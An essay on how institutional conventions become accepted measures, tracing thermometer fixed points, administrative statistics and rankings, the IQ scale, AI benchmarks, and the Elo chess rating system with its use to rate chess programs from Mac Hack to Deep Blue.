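# How institutional conventions harden into accepted measures of machine intelligence

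## What it takes for a number to become a measure

Measures of machine intelligence are numbers that researchers, companies and governments use to compare AI systems with one another, with earlier systems and with people. Some count correct answers on a fixed set of questions, others summarise the results of games or votes, and a few estimate how long a task a system can finish. Several were created for modest purposes. A chess federation wanted to rate its club members, a speech laboratory wanted to know how hard a recognition task was, the organisers of an image contest needed a scoring rule, and a university group wanted to rank chatbots by users' votes. People outside those groups later used the numbers to judge how intelligent machines had become, and some forecasts and policy proposals now rely on them.

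All of these numbers depend on conventions. A convention is a rule that could have been different and that works because a group keeps to it, like driving on the left. It hardens when it comes to serve as a measure and people stop questioning its rules. Hardening is not necessarily a mistake. Temperature went through it, and few people would say that a thermometer measures only a custom. Early thermometer makers also faced a simple version of a difficulty that recurs with every measure of intelligence.

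### The thermometer

To check that a thermometer is accurate, one must already know the temperature. The philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature* (2004) centers on this circular problem, and a set of lecture notes on the book, NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, breaks it into four steps. An investigator wants to measure a quantity X, here temperature. X can't be observed directly, so the investigator infers it from something observable, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury. The inference needs a law that gives X as a function of Y. But testing that law requires independent values of X, which the investigator does not have.

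In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that every maker of thermometers kept his own standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another". The first remedy was the fixed point, an event that always happens at the same temperature, so that any maker can mark it on the glass. A fixed point is one kind of anchor, a point on a scale fixed by decision. The NYU notes list some of the candidates, including melting butter, deep caves, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, the heat of blood, and the hottest water in which a person could hold a hand still.

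People had no thermometer to check which of these events always happened at the same temperature, so they started from sensation, which is crude but good enough to tell ice from steam. They then used thermoscopes, tubes of fluid without numbers that show only whether one thing is warmer than another. People came to trust thermoscopes because they mostly agreed with the hand, and later trusted them over the hand when the two disagreed. For example, someone who moves one hand from hot water and the other from cold into the same lukewarm basin will feel two temperatures, while the thermoscope shows one. An event made a better fixed point if the thermoscope returned to the same mark each time it occurred.

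Boiling water did well in this test at first, but its temperature turned out to vary too. The Swiss natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask to rid water of dissolved air, and the purged water did not boil until 112.2°C. In 1812 Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that the vessel also mattered, since water that boiled at 100°C in metal had to reach about 101.2°C in glass. Henry Cavendish, who served on a Royal Society committee on the problem from 1776, proposed holding the thermometer in the steam instead of the water. That worked, although a century later John Aitken showed that dust-free steam can cool below its usual condensation point without condensing. Chang observes that the steam point was steady because air on earth happens to be dusty nearly everywhere and always.

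Fixing two points on a scale does not determine the values between them. Suppose a maker marks 0 and 100 on thermometers of mercury, alcohol and water and divides each tube evenly. When the mercury stands at 50, the alcohol stands at 44 and the water at 26. De Luc tried to find the most accurate fluid by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the temperature each mixture should have. Where he calculated 40 degrees, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he chose mercury. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at any temperature. He had no independent way to defend this assumption, which was as untested as the assumption that mercury expands evenly, and John Dalton rejected it in 1808.

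In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault got further by requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other, a condition he called comparability. Mercury thermometers failed to meet it at high temperatures. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of one French crystal read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354.0. Two air thermometers that Regnault filled at different densities did meet the condition, staying within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to 340 degrees. He then stopped using mercury thermometers above 100 degrees.

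Comparability assumes only that a real property has one value in a given situation. It can expose a bad instrument but cannot prove that a good one is correct, since two types of thermometer might each be consistent and still disagree. Regnault found something close to this when a thermometer filled with another gas differed from the air thermometer by almost three degrees near 320. He also used mercury thermometers inside his air apparatus, where their errors would have little effect. Chang calls this pattern epistemic iteration, in which investigators accept an imperfect standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. According to the NYU notes, progress on this view means greater accuracy, consistency or scope. Investigators cannot judge progress by closeness to the truth, because they have no independent access to the truth for comparison.

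Philosophers have drawn opposite lessons from this history. Ernst Mach argued in 1896 that there is no fact about which fluid expands most evenly until people choose a standard fluid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* summarizes the realist reply that this view cannot explain error, improvement, or why different procedures so often arrive at similar results. I think both sides are partly right, because a committee could choose the numbers 0 and 100 but could not decree that two thermometers containing air of different densities would agree.

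### Numbers in administration

Most numbers that govern people's lives come from offices, where people have to agree on what to count as well as how to count it. Alain Desrosières, a statistician and historian at INSEE, the French national statistics bureau, held that quantifying means first agreeing and then measuring, and that users of statistics tend to forget the first step. In *The Economics of Convention and Statistics*, Desrosières (2011) recalls a 1971 study of how French officials had classified industries since the eighteenth century. The officials sorted industries at first by raw material, later by production technique, and finally by the use of the product. A maker of wooden carts might belong with timber under the first rule and with vehicles under the last. Two counts of "the timber industry" a century apart could therefore both be accurate but cover different things.

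Desrosières also describes a loop that has no counterpart in thermometry. Employers and unions negotiate job categories for wage agreements, and statisticians adopt those categories for their surveys, then "rediscover" in the results the management model that produced the categories. Redrawing a temperature scale does not change how mercury expands, but people and firms do rearrange themselves around the classes that officials put them in.

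The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to strict numerical rules when outsiders do not trust their judgement. His best-known example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and levees. In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places, as The Corner House's *Cost-Benefit Analysis* recounts, and in the following decade Congress put large sums into flood control. A 1936 law required a project's benefits to exceed its costs. Railways, electric utilities and rival federal agencies contested the Corps's figures, and under that pressure the Corps and its competitors wrote ever more detailed rules for what counted as a benefit and how to value it in money. French state engineers, whose standing was more secure, also calculated but could rely more openly on their own discretion. Porter's argument explains the demand for numbers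 that anyone can check, but it does not establish whether those numbers are good measures, since a rule can be valuable to a distrusted agency simply because it limits the agency's discretion.

Cost-benefit analysis is also a clear case of commensuration, which means turning different things into amounts of one common quantity so that people can rank them. In *Commensuration as a Social Process*, Espeland and Stevens (1998) treat it as a form of power as well as a technique, and ask what is at stake when people insist that two things have no common measure. Espeland had studied a case in Arizona, where a proposed dam threatened to force the Yavapai of the Fort McDowell Reservation off their ancestral land. As she describes in *Legally Mediated Identity*, the Bureau of Reclamation adopted a formal decision framework to prepare the environmental statement that federal law required. Such frameworks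 weigh each alternative by its effects on common scales. Many Yavapai objected to the comparison itself, because giving the land a score, even a very high one, treats it as something that enough water or money could outweigh.

Espeland later worked with the sociologist Michael Sauder to study how the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings changed American law schools. The magazine scores all the schools by a single formula, whether they train corporate lawyers or are devoted to public service. Espeland and Sauder interviewed deans, admissions staff and others, and in 2007 they used the term reactivity for the way people change their behaviour because they are being measured. They traced it to two mechanisms, commensuration and the self-fulfilling prophecy. Commensuration places every school a precise distance above or below every other. The self-fulfilling prophecy begins when applicants treat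 a small difference in rank as a real difference in quality. The stronger applicants choose the higher school, and their grades and test scores then push it up in the next ranking.

The deans knew the ranking was a poor guide to quality and tried to resist it. *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021), an interview about the study, reports that they failed because they had no control over how applicants chose. Associate deans knew of colleagues who had lost their jobs over low numbers, and people skilled at managing the numbers were replacing them. Search committees asked candidates for dean, openly or not, what they would do about the rankings. Sauder suspects that deans appointed since then, who never knew a time before rankings, question them less, though he says this still needs research. If he is right, staff turnover alone can harden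 a measure.

### The IQ scale

Intelligence had a numerical scale long before anyone applied one to machines. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published the first widely used test in 1905, to identify Paris schoolchildren who needed special teaching. Early versions of the intelligence quotient, or IQ, divided a child's "mental age" by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, which makes little sense for adults. David Wechsler's tests, from 1939 on, replaced the quotient with a position in a crowd. The publisher gives the test to a large sample of people and converts raw scores by the rule

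IQ = 100 + 15 × z,

where z is the number of standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average) by which a person's result lies above or below the average for their age. Someone two standard deviations above the average gets 130, and has done better than about 98 in every 100 people.

The average of 100 and the standard deviation of 15 on the IQ scale are both choices. Another well-known test, the Stanford–Binet, used a standard deviation of 16 for many years, so a person who would score 130 on the first scale scored 132 on the second. This difference is as harmless as the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but other features of the IQ scale have no parallel in temperature scales. A score of 100 represents the average performance of a group of people at one date, and performance on the tests rose through much of the twentieth century, in many countries by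 roughly three points a decade. Publishers responded by testing new samples and setting the new average to 100, so identical answers earned a lower score than before. Publishers also commonly adjust the results to fit a bell curve, but this does not show that the step from 100 to 115 is the same amount of anything as the step from 115 to 130.

People nonetheless came to treat the number as something a person has. A psychologist compares a girl's test answers with those of a sample and reports a score of 130. Her parents then say that she has an IQ of 130, just as she has a height. Finally, somebody explains her good answers by her high IQ, which at that point is only another name for the good answers. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould attacked this reasoning in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) as reification, which means treating an abstraction as a thing.

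The reply to Gould is that IQ scores predict things that are not on the test. A task force of the American Psychological Association, chaired by Ulric Neisser, reported in 1996 that the scores correlate at about 0.5 with school grades, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated the correlation with job performance at 0.31, well below older estimates of around 0.5 but well above zero. People who do well on one sort of mental test also tend to do well on others, a little as Regnault's air thermometers agreed with each other. Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904, and later researchers have repeatedly found it.

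The scores have predictive power, so they carry some information, but it is harder to say whether they reflect a single quantity in the head. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues published a mathematical model in which separate abilities help each other to grow, and the model produces Spearman's pattern without a common cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Joel Michell objects that test designers have never seriously checked whether the attributes they study are quantitative. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh answer that data could refute the statistical models behind modern tests, so the models provide an indirect check.

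Psychologists discuss these matters as questions of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Under Borsboom's strict standard, the quality must exist and differences in it must cause the differences in scores. A test can be useful for predicting grades without meeting that standard. The quality may also have no settled meaning for a test to capture. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, a paper for the Philosophy of Science Association's 2018 meeting, argues that people cannot standardise the meaning of quality of life as they can that of temperature. Intelligence may well be closer to quality of life in this respect.

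### Convenience, or contact with something real

These cases suggest two rival explanations of why a measure hardens. One is that it suits institutions with the power to impose it. It is inexpensive to use, looks impartial, and lets a funder or a magazine rank what it could not otherwise compare, and soon too many careers depend on it for anyone to drop it. The other is that the measure tracks something real, so people who use it make fewer mistakes than people who don't. Both explanations can be true of the same number. The philosophical positions behind them are also compatible, because a rule that people choose freely can still pick out a property that already existed.

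Knowing that a committee defined a number does little to settle whether it is a measure. The sociologist George Bohrnstedt, in a review of the subject in the National Academies' *Measurement in the Social Sciences*, noted that standardisation is a social process of negotiation in physics as much as in other fields. Changing the arbitrary rules provides better evidence. If competitors rank in much the same order under a different but equally sensible set of questions, or another scoring formula, then the order does not come from the rules alone. Agreement between instruments built on different principles is stronger evidence still, provided that their makers did not tune one to match the other.

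Prediction also counts, but only when the measure does not help cause the outcome it predicts. This year's law school ranking would predict next year's student grades rather well, because applicants use it to choose schools. The same concern applies to IQ wherever schools use test scores to decide who gets better teaching. A test of the measure should therefore use outcomes that the institution keeping the score does not influence, and should check what happens once people try to raise the number. If a school's ranking rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not, the link between them was weaker than it seemed.

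How people respond when a measure fails is also informative. Regnault abandoned a familiar instrument when it failed his test. An institution that keeps using a number after its failures are widely known, as the law schools did, probably has some reason other than accuracy.

### Benchmarks

The usual measuring instrument in AI is the benchmark. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues explain in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that the word comes from land surveying, where a surveyor cut a horizontal groove into a surface to support a levelling rod and measured other heights from there. In computing, a benchmark is now a fixed task, dataset and scoring rule that people use to compare systems.

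*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) introduces the idea with MNIST, a task in which a program must identify a handwritten digit, from 0 to 9, in a small grey image. Researchers train the program on 60,000 labelled images and then test it on 10,000 new ones, called the test set. The score is the share it identifies correctly. Current methods reach about 99.87%, or 13 mistakes in 10,000. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks programs by score. If a volunteer read the same test images and got 20 wrong, the resulting score of 99.8% could serve as a human baseline, a score for programs to beat, and the best programs would already have beaten it.

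Freiesleben and Zezulka compare a benchmark to an intelligence test, with the program as the test taker and the images as the questions. If the program had no access to the test images in training, and the images are a large random sample of some population of digits, then statistics alone justifies treating its score as a good estimate of how it would do on further digits from that population. The claim that the program can read handwriting is broader, because it also covers letters, joined-up script, smudged envelopes and much else that the 10,000 images do not contain. The score doesn't measure how the program would do on these, so the broader claim needs other evidence. This is the same problem of construct validity that arose with the child.

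From 1956 to 1987, according to Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rival schools of AI research pursued different theories of intelligence and had no shared standard for judging progress. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, but did not specify how to assess progress towards that goal. In 1966 Seymour Papert set a group of students at MIT to build a significant part of a visual system over one summer. Disappointments of this kind led the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a main funder of the field, to organise research in the late 1980s as contests on shared data with automatic scoring, an approach called the common task method. Before then, researchers seldom had an agreed number for comparing the intelligence of two programs,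 except in a few pursuits such as chess, where people already kept score.

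## Chess ratings, and computers placed on the players' scale

Chess had tournaments and champions long before it had numerical ratings. Into the early twentieth century, Americans described a player's strength with vague labels such as "first-class" or "Rook player", which meant someone weak enough that a master could start the game without a rook (McCrary, 2025). The country had few tournaments and no set method for deciding its champion. Several national associations failed before two merged in 1939 to form the United States Chess Federation (USCF), which had about 1,000 members in August 1940, according to the World Chess Hall of Fame.

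### A service for members

In July 1950 the federation adopted a rating system that its statistician, Kenneth Harkness, had invented. *The Ratings of Chessplayers* (Wall, 2020) gives the rule, which was simple enough to work out by hand. A player's rating for an event was the average rating of the opponents, plus ten points for every percentage point the player scored above 50%, or minus ten for every percentage point below. A player who scored 60% against opponents averaging 1800 earned 1900. The first list appeared that November, with 2,306 players and Reuben Fine at the top on 2817.

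Ratings cost money to calculate, and the federation wanted players to join in return. Its magazine, *Chess Life*, printed everybody's rating in the first two lists, but after that, players below master rank had to become members, at $3 a year, to have theirs printed. Readers accused the magazine of dictatorship, and its editor, Montgomery Major, replied in an editorial that Americans expect to pay for what they get. Chess for All Ages' *USCF Rating Lists in the 1950s* (2017), a post on a chess history blog, reproduces the editorial. In a later editorial, transcribed in the same blog's *Early USCF Rating Issues* (2017), Major urged clubs to report even their weakest events, because gaps in the data would favour some regions over others. The committee for the 1951 US Championship used the list as a guide when inviting extra players, according to Chess for All Ages (2017), but stressed that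 it was not obliged to follow it.

By July 1951 Major was complaining that many players thought a rating granted or denied them the title of master, which it "was never intended" to do. He compared ratings to yearly batting averages in baseball and proposed a separate honorary title for masters whose current results had slipped, as Chess for All Ages' *Master Ratings and Master Titles* (2017) documents. The confusion was understandable, since the published figure was a player's best result from any of several recent periods. Isaac Kashdan, one of the country's strongest players, played no rated games between the first two lists but dropped a class because his good year of 1947 no longer counted.

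Harkness also used the ratings to make forecasts. Before an international tournament at Havana in 1952, he predicted a very close finish between Samuel Reshevsky, rated 2704, and Miguel Najdorf, rated 2714, and the two tied for first. *The Harkness Rating System* (2017), from Chess for All Ages, reprints the forecast and Harkness's cheerful review of it. The result is weak evidence for the ratings, because the same two players had already finished first and second in two recent tournaments, and an informed fan could have picked them without a rating.

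The Harkness rule also had an arithmetical flaw. A player rated 2400 who wins every game against opponents rated 1800 receives a figure of 1800 + 500 = 2300 for the event, which is 100 points below the player's old rating despite a perfect score.

### Elo's assumption

In 1959 the federation's president, Jerry Spann, set up a committee to review the rating system and made Arpad Elo its chairman. Elo was a physicist at Marquette University in Milwaukee who had won the Wisconsin chess championship many times. In *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, Elo (1978) observes that players accepted the older systems because the rankings generally agreed with knowledgeable players' own estimates. Early thermoscopes had earned trust similarly, because their readings agreed with what people felt by touch. Elo wanted a firmer basis, and suspected that a formula not derived from first principles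 would hide assumptions that might be false.

Elo openly stated his assumption that a player's quality of play varies around an average in a bell curve, with small deviations common and large ones rare. This quality can't be observed directly, so he inferred it from wins, draws and losses. He gave every player's performances a standard deviation of 200 points, which was already the width of a class on the federation's scale. He reasoned that within such a class, the weakest player on a good day plays about as well as the strongest on a bad day.

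The result of a game depends on the difference between the two players' performances on the day. If the performances are independent and each has a standard deviation of 200, their difference has a standard deviation of 200 × √2, or about 283. A player rated 200 points higher therefore starts with an advantage of 200/283, or about 0.71 standard deviations. On a bell curve, that advantage corresponds to an expected score of 0.76, or 76 points from 100 games when a win counts 1 and a draw ½.

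The USCF began using the system in 1960. FIDE, the world chess federation, adopted it in 1970 and also used it as a basis for awarding international titles. Convenience played a part. FIDE's president at the time, the former world champion Max Euwe, later called the ratings an invaluable administrative tool and an attractive publicity instrument. FIDE's *Anniversary of Arpad Elo* adds that the pocket calculator, which arrived the year FIDE adopted the system, greatly eased the growing load of calculations. There was also some reason to think the method was more than one committee's preference, because Gyorgy Karoly and Roger Cook built a system on the same principles for the chess association of New South Wales at almost the same time and, according to Elo, quite independently.

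### The formula and a worked game

The version of Elo's system that most people now meet uses a slightly different curve, the logistic. The USCF later moved to it, while FIDE kept a table of Elo's original kind. It is easy to derive. Give each player a positive number S for strength, and suppose that when A meets B the points divide, on average, in proportion to strength. A's expected score is then

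E = S_A / (S_A + S_B).

A player three times as strong as an opponent expects three points out of every four. Ratios are awkward to print in a list, so define the rating R as 400 times the base-10 logarithm of S, which makes S equal to 10^(R/400). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by S_A gives

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

The formula's result depends only on the difference between the two ratings. This implies that if A outscores B three to one, and B outscores C three to one, then A must outscore C nine to one. That could turn out to be false, as it would in a game where styles beat each other in a circle, like rock, paper, scissors.

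Over most of the range the two curves are nearly the same.

| Rating difference | Expected score, Elo's bell curve | Expected score, logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 600 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The logistic curve and the bell curve predict different scores when one player is much stronger than the other. At a rating difference of 600, the logistic curve gives the weaker player about 3 points in 100 games, and the bell curve gives fewer than 2. Elo knew that large errors occur in long series of measurements more often than the bell curve predicts.

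After each event the system moves a player's rating towards the results:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score).

K, the update factor, sets how much a single game can change a rating. Suppose a player rated 1800 meets one rated 2000, with K at 32. The weaker player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(200/400)) = 1/(1 + 3.16) = 0.24. A win adds 32 × (1 − 0.24), or about 24 points, raising the player's rating to 1824 and lowering the opponent's to 1976. A draw would raise the weaker player's rating by about 8 points, and a loss would lower it by about 8. If the ratings are right, gains and losses cancel over many games. If the weaker player is better than 1800, gains will exceed losses until the rating catches up.

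### What people decided

Several parts of this rating system are choices. The 400 sets the size of a point, and replacing it with 800 would double every gap between players' ratings without changing any prediction. The level of the scale is also a choice, because adding 1,000 to everyone's rating leaves the gaps the same. Elo's first full account of the system, which the USCF (1961) printed in *Chess Life*, calls the scale "arbitrary". A rating of 2000 originally meant a player who scored 50% in the US Open. That definition lapsed as the tournament drew a wider range of entrants, but the number stayed. In his book, Elo explains that the 2000 mark, the 200-point classes and the four-digit ratings were "steeped in tradition" when he arrived, and that he kept them because players were used to them.

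The choice of K reflects a judgement about how fast players change. FIDE used 10 for its experienced masters and long tournaments, while the USCF used 32 because most of its events lasted a weekend and its members varied more. Rating bodies also decide how many points each class requires. According to *The First USCF National Rating Lists*, a master needed 2300 points in 1950. By 1961 the threshold was 2200.

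A newcomer's starting rating matters little if the player then meets many others. Elo showed this with nine masters from the time of Paul Morphy, the American who beat the best players of Europe in the 1850s. He took 342 games from 1846 to 1862 and gave all nine players a rating of 500. He then calculated new ratings from each player's results, replaced the old ratings with them, and repeated the calculation. After a few rounds, Morphy stood at 695 and Adolf Anderssen at 552. Elo wrote that adding about 2,000 to each rating would place them on FIDE's scale. The results produced the 143-point gap between the two players, but Elo supplied the 500 and the 2,000.

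This procedure works only if games connect the players. If the members of two clubs never play each other, each club can still produce sensible ratings, but a 1700 in one has no fixed relation to a 1700 in the other. Players linked by games form a rating pool, and a rating has meaning only within its pool. In slides from the University at Buffalo, a lecturer notes that his chess rating is higher than the Elo rating of 1704 held by the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, but that this does not mean he outranks them. Even within one federation, a player can now have several ratings. *The US Chess Rating system* (Glickman and Doan, 2025) sets out rules for six separate systems, which divide games by speed and by whether they are played online.

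Ratings from different periods are also hard to compare. A young player who improves takes points from opponents who play as well as before, so without correction the ratings of steady players drift down. In 1961 the federation corrected for this by giving every player one point for each event of 6 to 10 rounds and two for a longer one. Elo compared the administrator's job to managing a currency. He thought his scale had stayed reasonably constant over 125 years of master play but conceded that the evidence might be circumstantial.

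### Elo's tests and his warnings

Elo thought a rating system should be tested by how well it predicted scores, not by whether it agreed with expert opinion. When Bobby Fischer played Boris Spassky for the world title in 1972, the ratings implied that Fischer would score 13.4 points in the 20 games they actually played, and he scored 12.5. For a larger test, Elo pooled 1,514 players from the US Opens of 1973 to 1975 and subtracted each player's expected score from the actual one. If the differences were due to chance alone, their standard deviation over twelve rounds should have been slightly under 1.73 points. It was 1.65, and the differences closely followed the bell curve.

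That is good evidence that the ratings helped predict future results. But in the same tournaments, juniors rated under 1700 gained an average of 30.8 points per tournament, while adults over 1700 lost 10.7, because the juniors had improved faster than their ratings. A rating is an average of past results, so it lags behind any player who is improving quickly, as chess programs soon would be.

Elo worried more about readers who trusted the numbers too much. ChessBase's *Arpad Emre Elo* quotes him as writing that ratings are "merely a comparison of performances, no more and no less". He likened rating players to measuring the position of a bobbing cork with a yardstick that sways in the wind. He calculated that a rating from five games has a standard deviation of about 126 points, which falls to 63 after twenty games and 28 after a hundred. He wanted at least thirty games before treating a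 rating as established.

### Machines enter the tournaments

Computers could be placed on this scale with no change to its rules, because the formula uses only the results of games. Elo held that the game mattered, not the player, and he objected to separating rating pools by race, sex or age.

Mac Hack VI, which Richard Greenblatt and others wrote at MIT, entered a tournament in Massachusetts in January 1967. It lost four games and drew one, for a rating of 1243. Later that year it became the first program to beat a person in official tournament play, and its rating settled somewhere above 1400, the level of a modest club player. For the first time, a machine's ability at a respected intellectual task was rated on the same scale as people's.

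In 1980 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin endowed a prize that set ratings as goals for chess programs. It offered $5,000 for the first program to earn a master's rating, $10,000 for the first to perform at 2500 over 25 consecutive games, and $100,000 for the first to beat the world champion. Belle, a special-purpose machine that Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Laboratories, won the first award in 1983 with a rating of about 2250, which would have made it an expert on the 1950 list. Deep Thought, built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, won the second. In 1988 it tied for first in a strong tournament in California, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen there, and reached a rating of about 2550.

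Its successor at IBM, Deep Blue, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997 by 3½ points to 2½. Deep Blue never had a rating. IBM dismantled it after the match, and the historian Ensmenger (2011) points out in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* that six games against one opponent were too few to give it one. Under the rating formula, a score of 3½ out of 6 corresponds to a lead of 58 points. Kasparov was then rated 2795, so Deep Blue's estimated rating is about 2850. By Elo's table, the standard deviation of a figure based on six games is more than 100 points, so Deep Blue could have been somewhat weaker than Kasparov and still have won.

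A rating predicts results against the general run of opponents, so it can also mislead when a player has prepared for one particular weakness. In 1984 David Levy, a Scottish international master rated around 2300, played a match against Cray Blitz, a program that had performed at about master level. On those ratings the program should have scored between one and two points out of four, but it scored none. Levy had studied how programs went wrong and steered for quiet positions in which they had no plan.

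### How much a deeper search is worth

Nearly all these programs chose their moves by minimax search. The program lists the moves it could make, then every reply, then every answer to that reply, and so on to a fixed number of plies (a ply is one move by one side). It scores the position at the end of each line, for instance by counting 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, with extra points for useful squares. It then works backwards, assuming each side always chooses its best move, to find the first move that leads to the best score it can force.

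The number of positions grows exponentially with depth. Ensmenger gives an average of 38 legal moves at each turn. A shortcut called alpha–beta pruning skips branches that cannot affect the choice. At best, it cuts the growth per ply from a factor of 38 to roughly the square root of 38, so each extra ply takes about six times as much computing.

Thompson wanted to know how much an extra ply of search improved Belle's play, so he played versions of the program that differed only in search depth against each other. The first series covered depths of three to eight plies and suggested a fairly steady gain of around 200 rating points per ply. Condon and Thompson published a second series in 1983, with depths of four to nine plies. They had each version play 20 games against every other and calculated ratings from all 300 games.

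| Depth in plies | Rating | Gain from the last ply | Score in 20 games against the version one ply shallower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1235 | – | – |
| 5 | 1570 | 335 | 15 |
| 6 | 1826 | 256 | 16½ |
| 7 | 2031 | 205 | 16 |
| 8 | 2208 | 177 | 15 |
| 9 | 2328 | 120 | 14½ |

The gains shrink steadily in the third column, which looks like diminishing returns. The last column is less clear. Under the logistic formula, its five scores correspond to leads of 191, 269, 241, 191 and 168 points, and chance alone moves a 20-game result by about 60 points. Three hundred games were enough to show that deeper search wins, but not how fast the benefit fades. Ernst Heinz later ran much longer matches between versions of newer programs and found diminishing returns with statistical confidence.

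Ratings based on games between versions of one program also called for caution because they tend to exaggerate how much the same change would improve results against people. The versions share the same knowledge and blind spots, so the one that searches deeper finds everything its opponent finds and a little more. It would not have that advantage over a person who thinks about the position differently. These games also measure only the differences between versions, so somebody had to set the overall level of the scale by other means.

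Tournament results provide a rough check. Belle examined about 160,000 positions a second and Deep Blue about 200 million, which is 1,250 times as many, or a little over ten doublings. Their ratings differ by some 600 points, or nearly 60 points per doubling. If each extra ply takes six times the computing, that is about 150 points per ply, in line with the later rows of Thompson's table. The gains were uneven, however. Deep Thought ran only about four times as fast as Belle and was rated 300 points higher, while Deep Blue ran nearly 300 times as fast as Deep Thought and gained about the same. Better knowledge of chess and better ways of choosing which lines to extend explain part of this. Some of it may also come from mixing US ratings with Kasparov's FIDE rating, since the two scales did not match exactly.

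### Forecasts from the curve

Computers' chess ratings rose year after year, which encouraged people to predict future progress by extending the trend. The earliest well-known forecast came before there was any such trend. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in the late 1950s that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took about forty.

Levy's forecast was a reaction to that kind of optimism. In 1968, a year after Mac Hack's first tournaments, he bet the AI researchers John McCarthy and Donald Michie that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. Others joined the bet, and the stakes reached £1,250. Levy relied mostly on his own judgement of how programs played, but the bet can also be expressed in rating points. The best program was about 900 points below him, so it would have had to gain about 90 points a year to catch up in time. He won the bet in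 1978 after beating the program Chess 4.7 by 3½ to 1½. In 1989 Deep Thought beat him 4–0.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on technology, estimated that programs were gaining about 45 points a year while the best human player stayed roughly level. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), he extrapolated from this and predicted that a computer would beat the world champion by 1998. Deep Blue won in 1997, so his date was about a year late. A program rated 1400 in 1967 that gained 45 points a year would reach 2800 in 1998. His rate was a good long-run average, but his date was somewhat lucky, because later starting points give earlier dates. The same rate reaches 2800 in 1995 from Belle's 2250 in 1983, and in 1994 from Deep Thought's 2550 in 1988.

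Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, used chess to support his estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain. By comparing the retina with computer vision programs, he had arrived at about 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). In an article published in 1998, he put Deep Blue's chess hardware at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of the brain's supposed total. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so the close match between them seemed to confirm the estimate. But Moravec wrote after the event and was free to choose the fraction. If Deep Blue had needed ten times the hardware, a third would have sounded plausible too. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a program running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with a performance rating of about 2900 while examining fewer than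 20,000 positions a second, around a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. A chess rating does not measure computing power, and it provides no fixed way to convert between the power of machines and brains.

The successful forecasts predicted one narrow thing, roughly when a machine would beat the best human at chess. They were right because the rating measured success at winning games, and because hardware and programs both kept improving. Many people had expected the win to mean more. Simon and William Chase wrote in 1973 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Kurzweil, more shrewdly, expected that people would think less of chess once a computer won.

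### The fruit fly of artificial intelligence

In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify using expensive computer time on chess. He called chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly on which geneticists did much of their early work. Researchers repeated the phrase for decades, generally meaning that chess was simple enough to study and rich enough to yield general lessons.

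Ensmenger takes the comparison between chess and the fruit fly more seriously than the researchers who made it. He argues that choosing chess favoured some kinds of AI research and held back others, as choosing the fly had done in genetics. Chess came with a written notation, a large literature, regular tournaments and a rating system. The ratings gave researchers a rising number to show when people working on language or reasoning had nothing comparable. This mattered a great deal in the 1970s, after a critical report to the British research council had helped to reduce funding for the field. Minimax search suited the situation well, because the same program became stronger on every faster computer. Claude Shannon, who wrote the first paper on programming a computer for chess in 1950, had preferred a selective method that would examine only promising moves, as masters do. Programmers largely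 abandoned that method after Chess 4.0, a minimax program, won the early computer championships.

This is reactivity, as described in the previous section, with researchers in the place of law school deans. Newell and Simon had insisted in 1958 that a program should find good moves for the right reasons, but a rating doesn't measure reasons. Psychologists meanwhile learned that human players seldom look more than a move or two ahead and rely largely on recognising patterns. By 1997, computers could beat the champion using a method that explained very little about how the champion played. McCarthy complained that year that if geneticists had worked the way computer chess researchers did, and had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing, "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

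Ensmenger's argument is persuasive about what chess research became, but it is harder to establish that AI as a whole lost much as a result. The evidence is mostly what researchers published and said, and we can't observe how the field would have developed in the 1970s without chess tournaments. Work on language also lacked data and fast computers, which a different choice of game would not have supplied. Ensmenger's claim that the strength of minimax programs grew linearly with hardware also needs correcting. Thompson's experiments suggest much slower growth, with a gain of at most a fixed number of rating points each time computing power is multiplied by a given factor.

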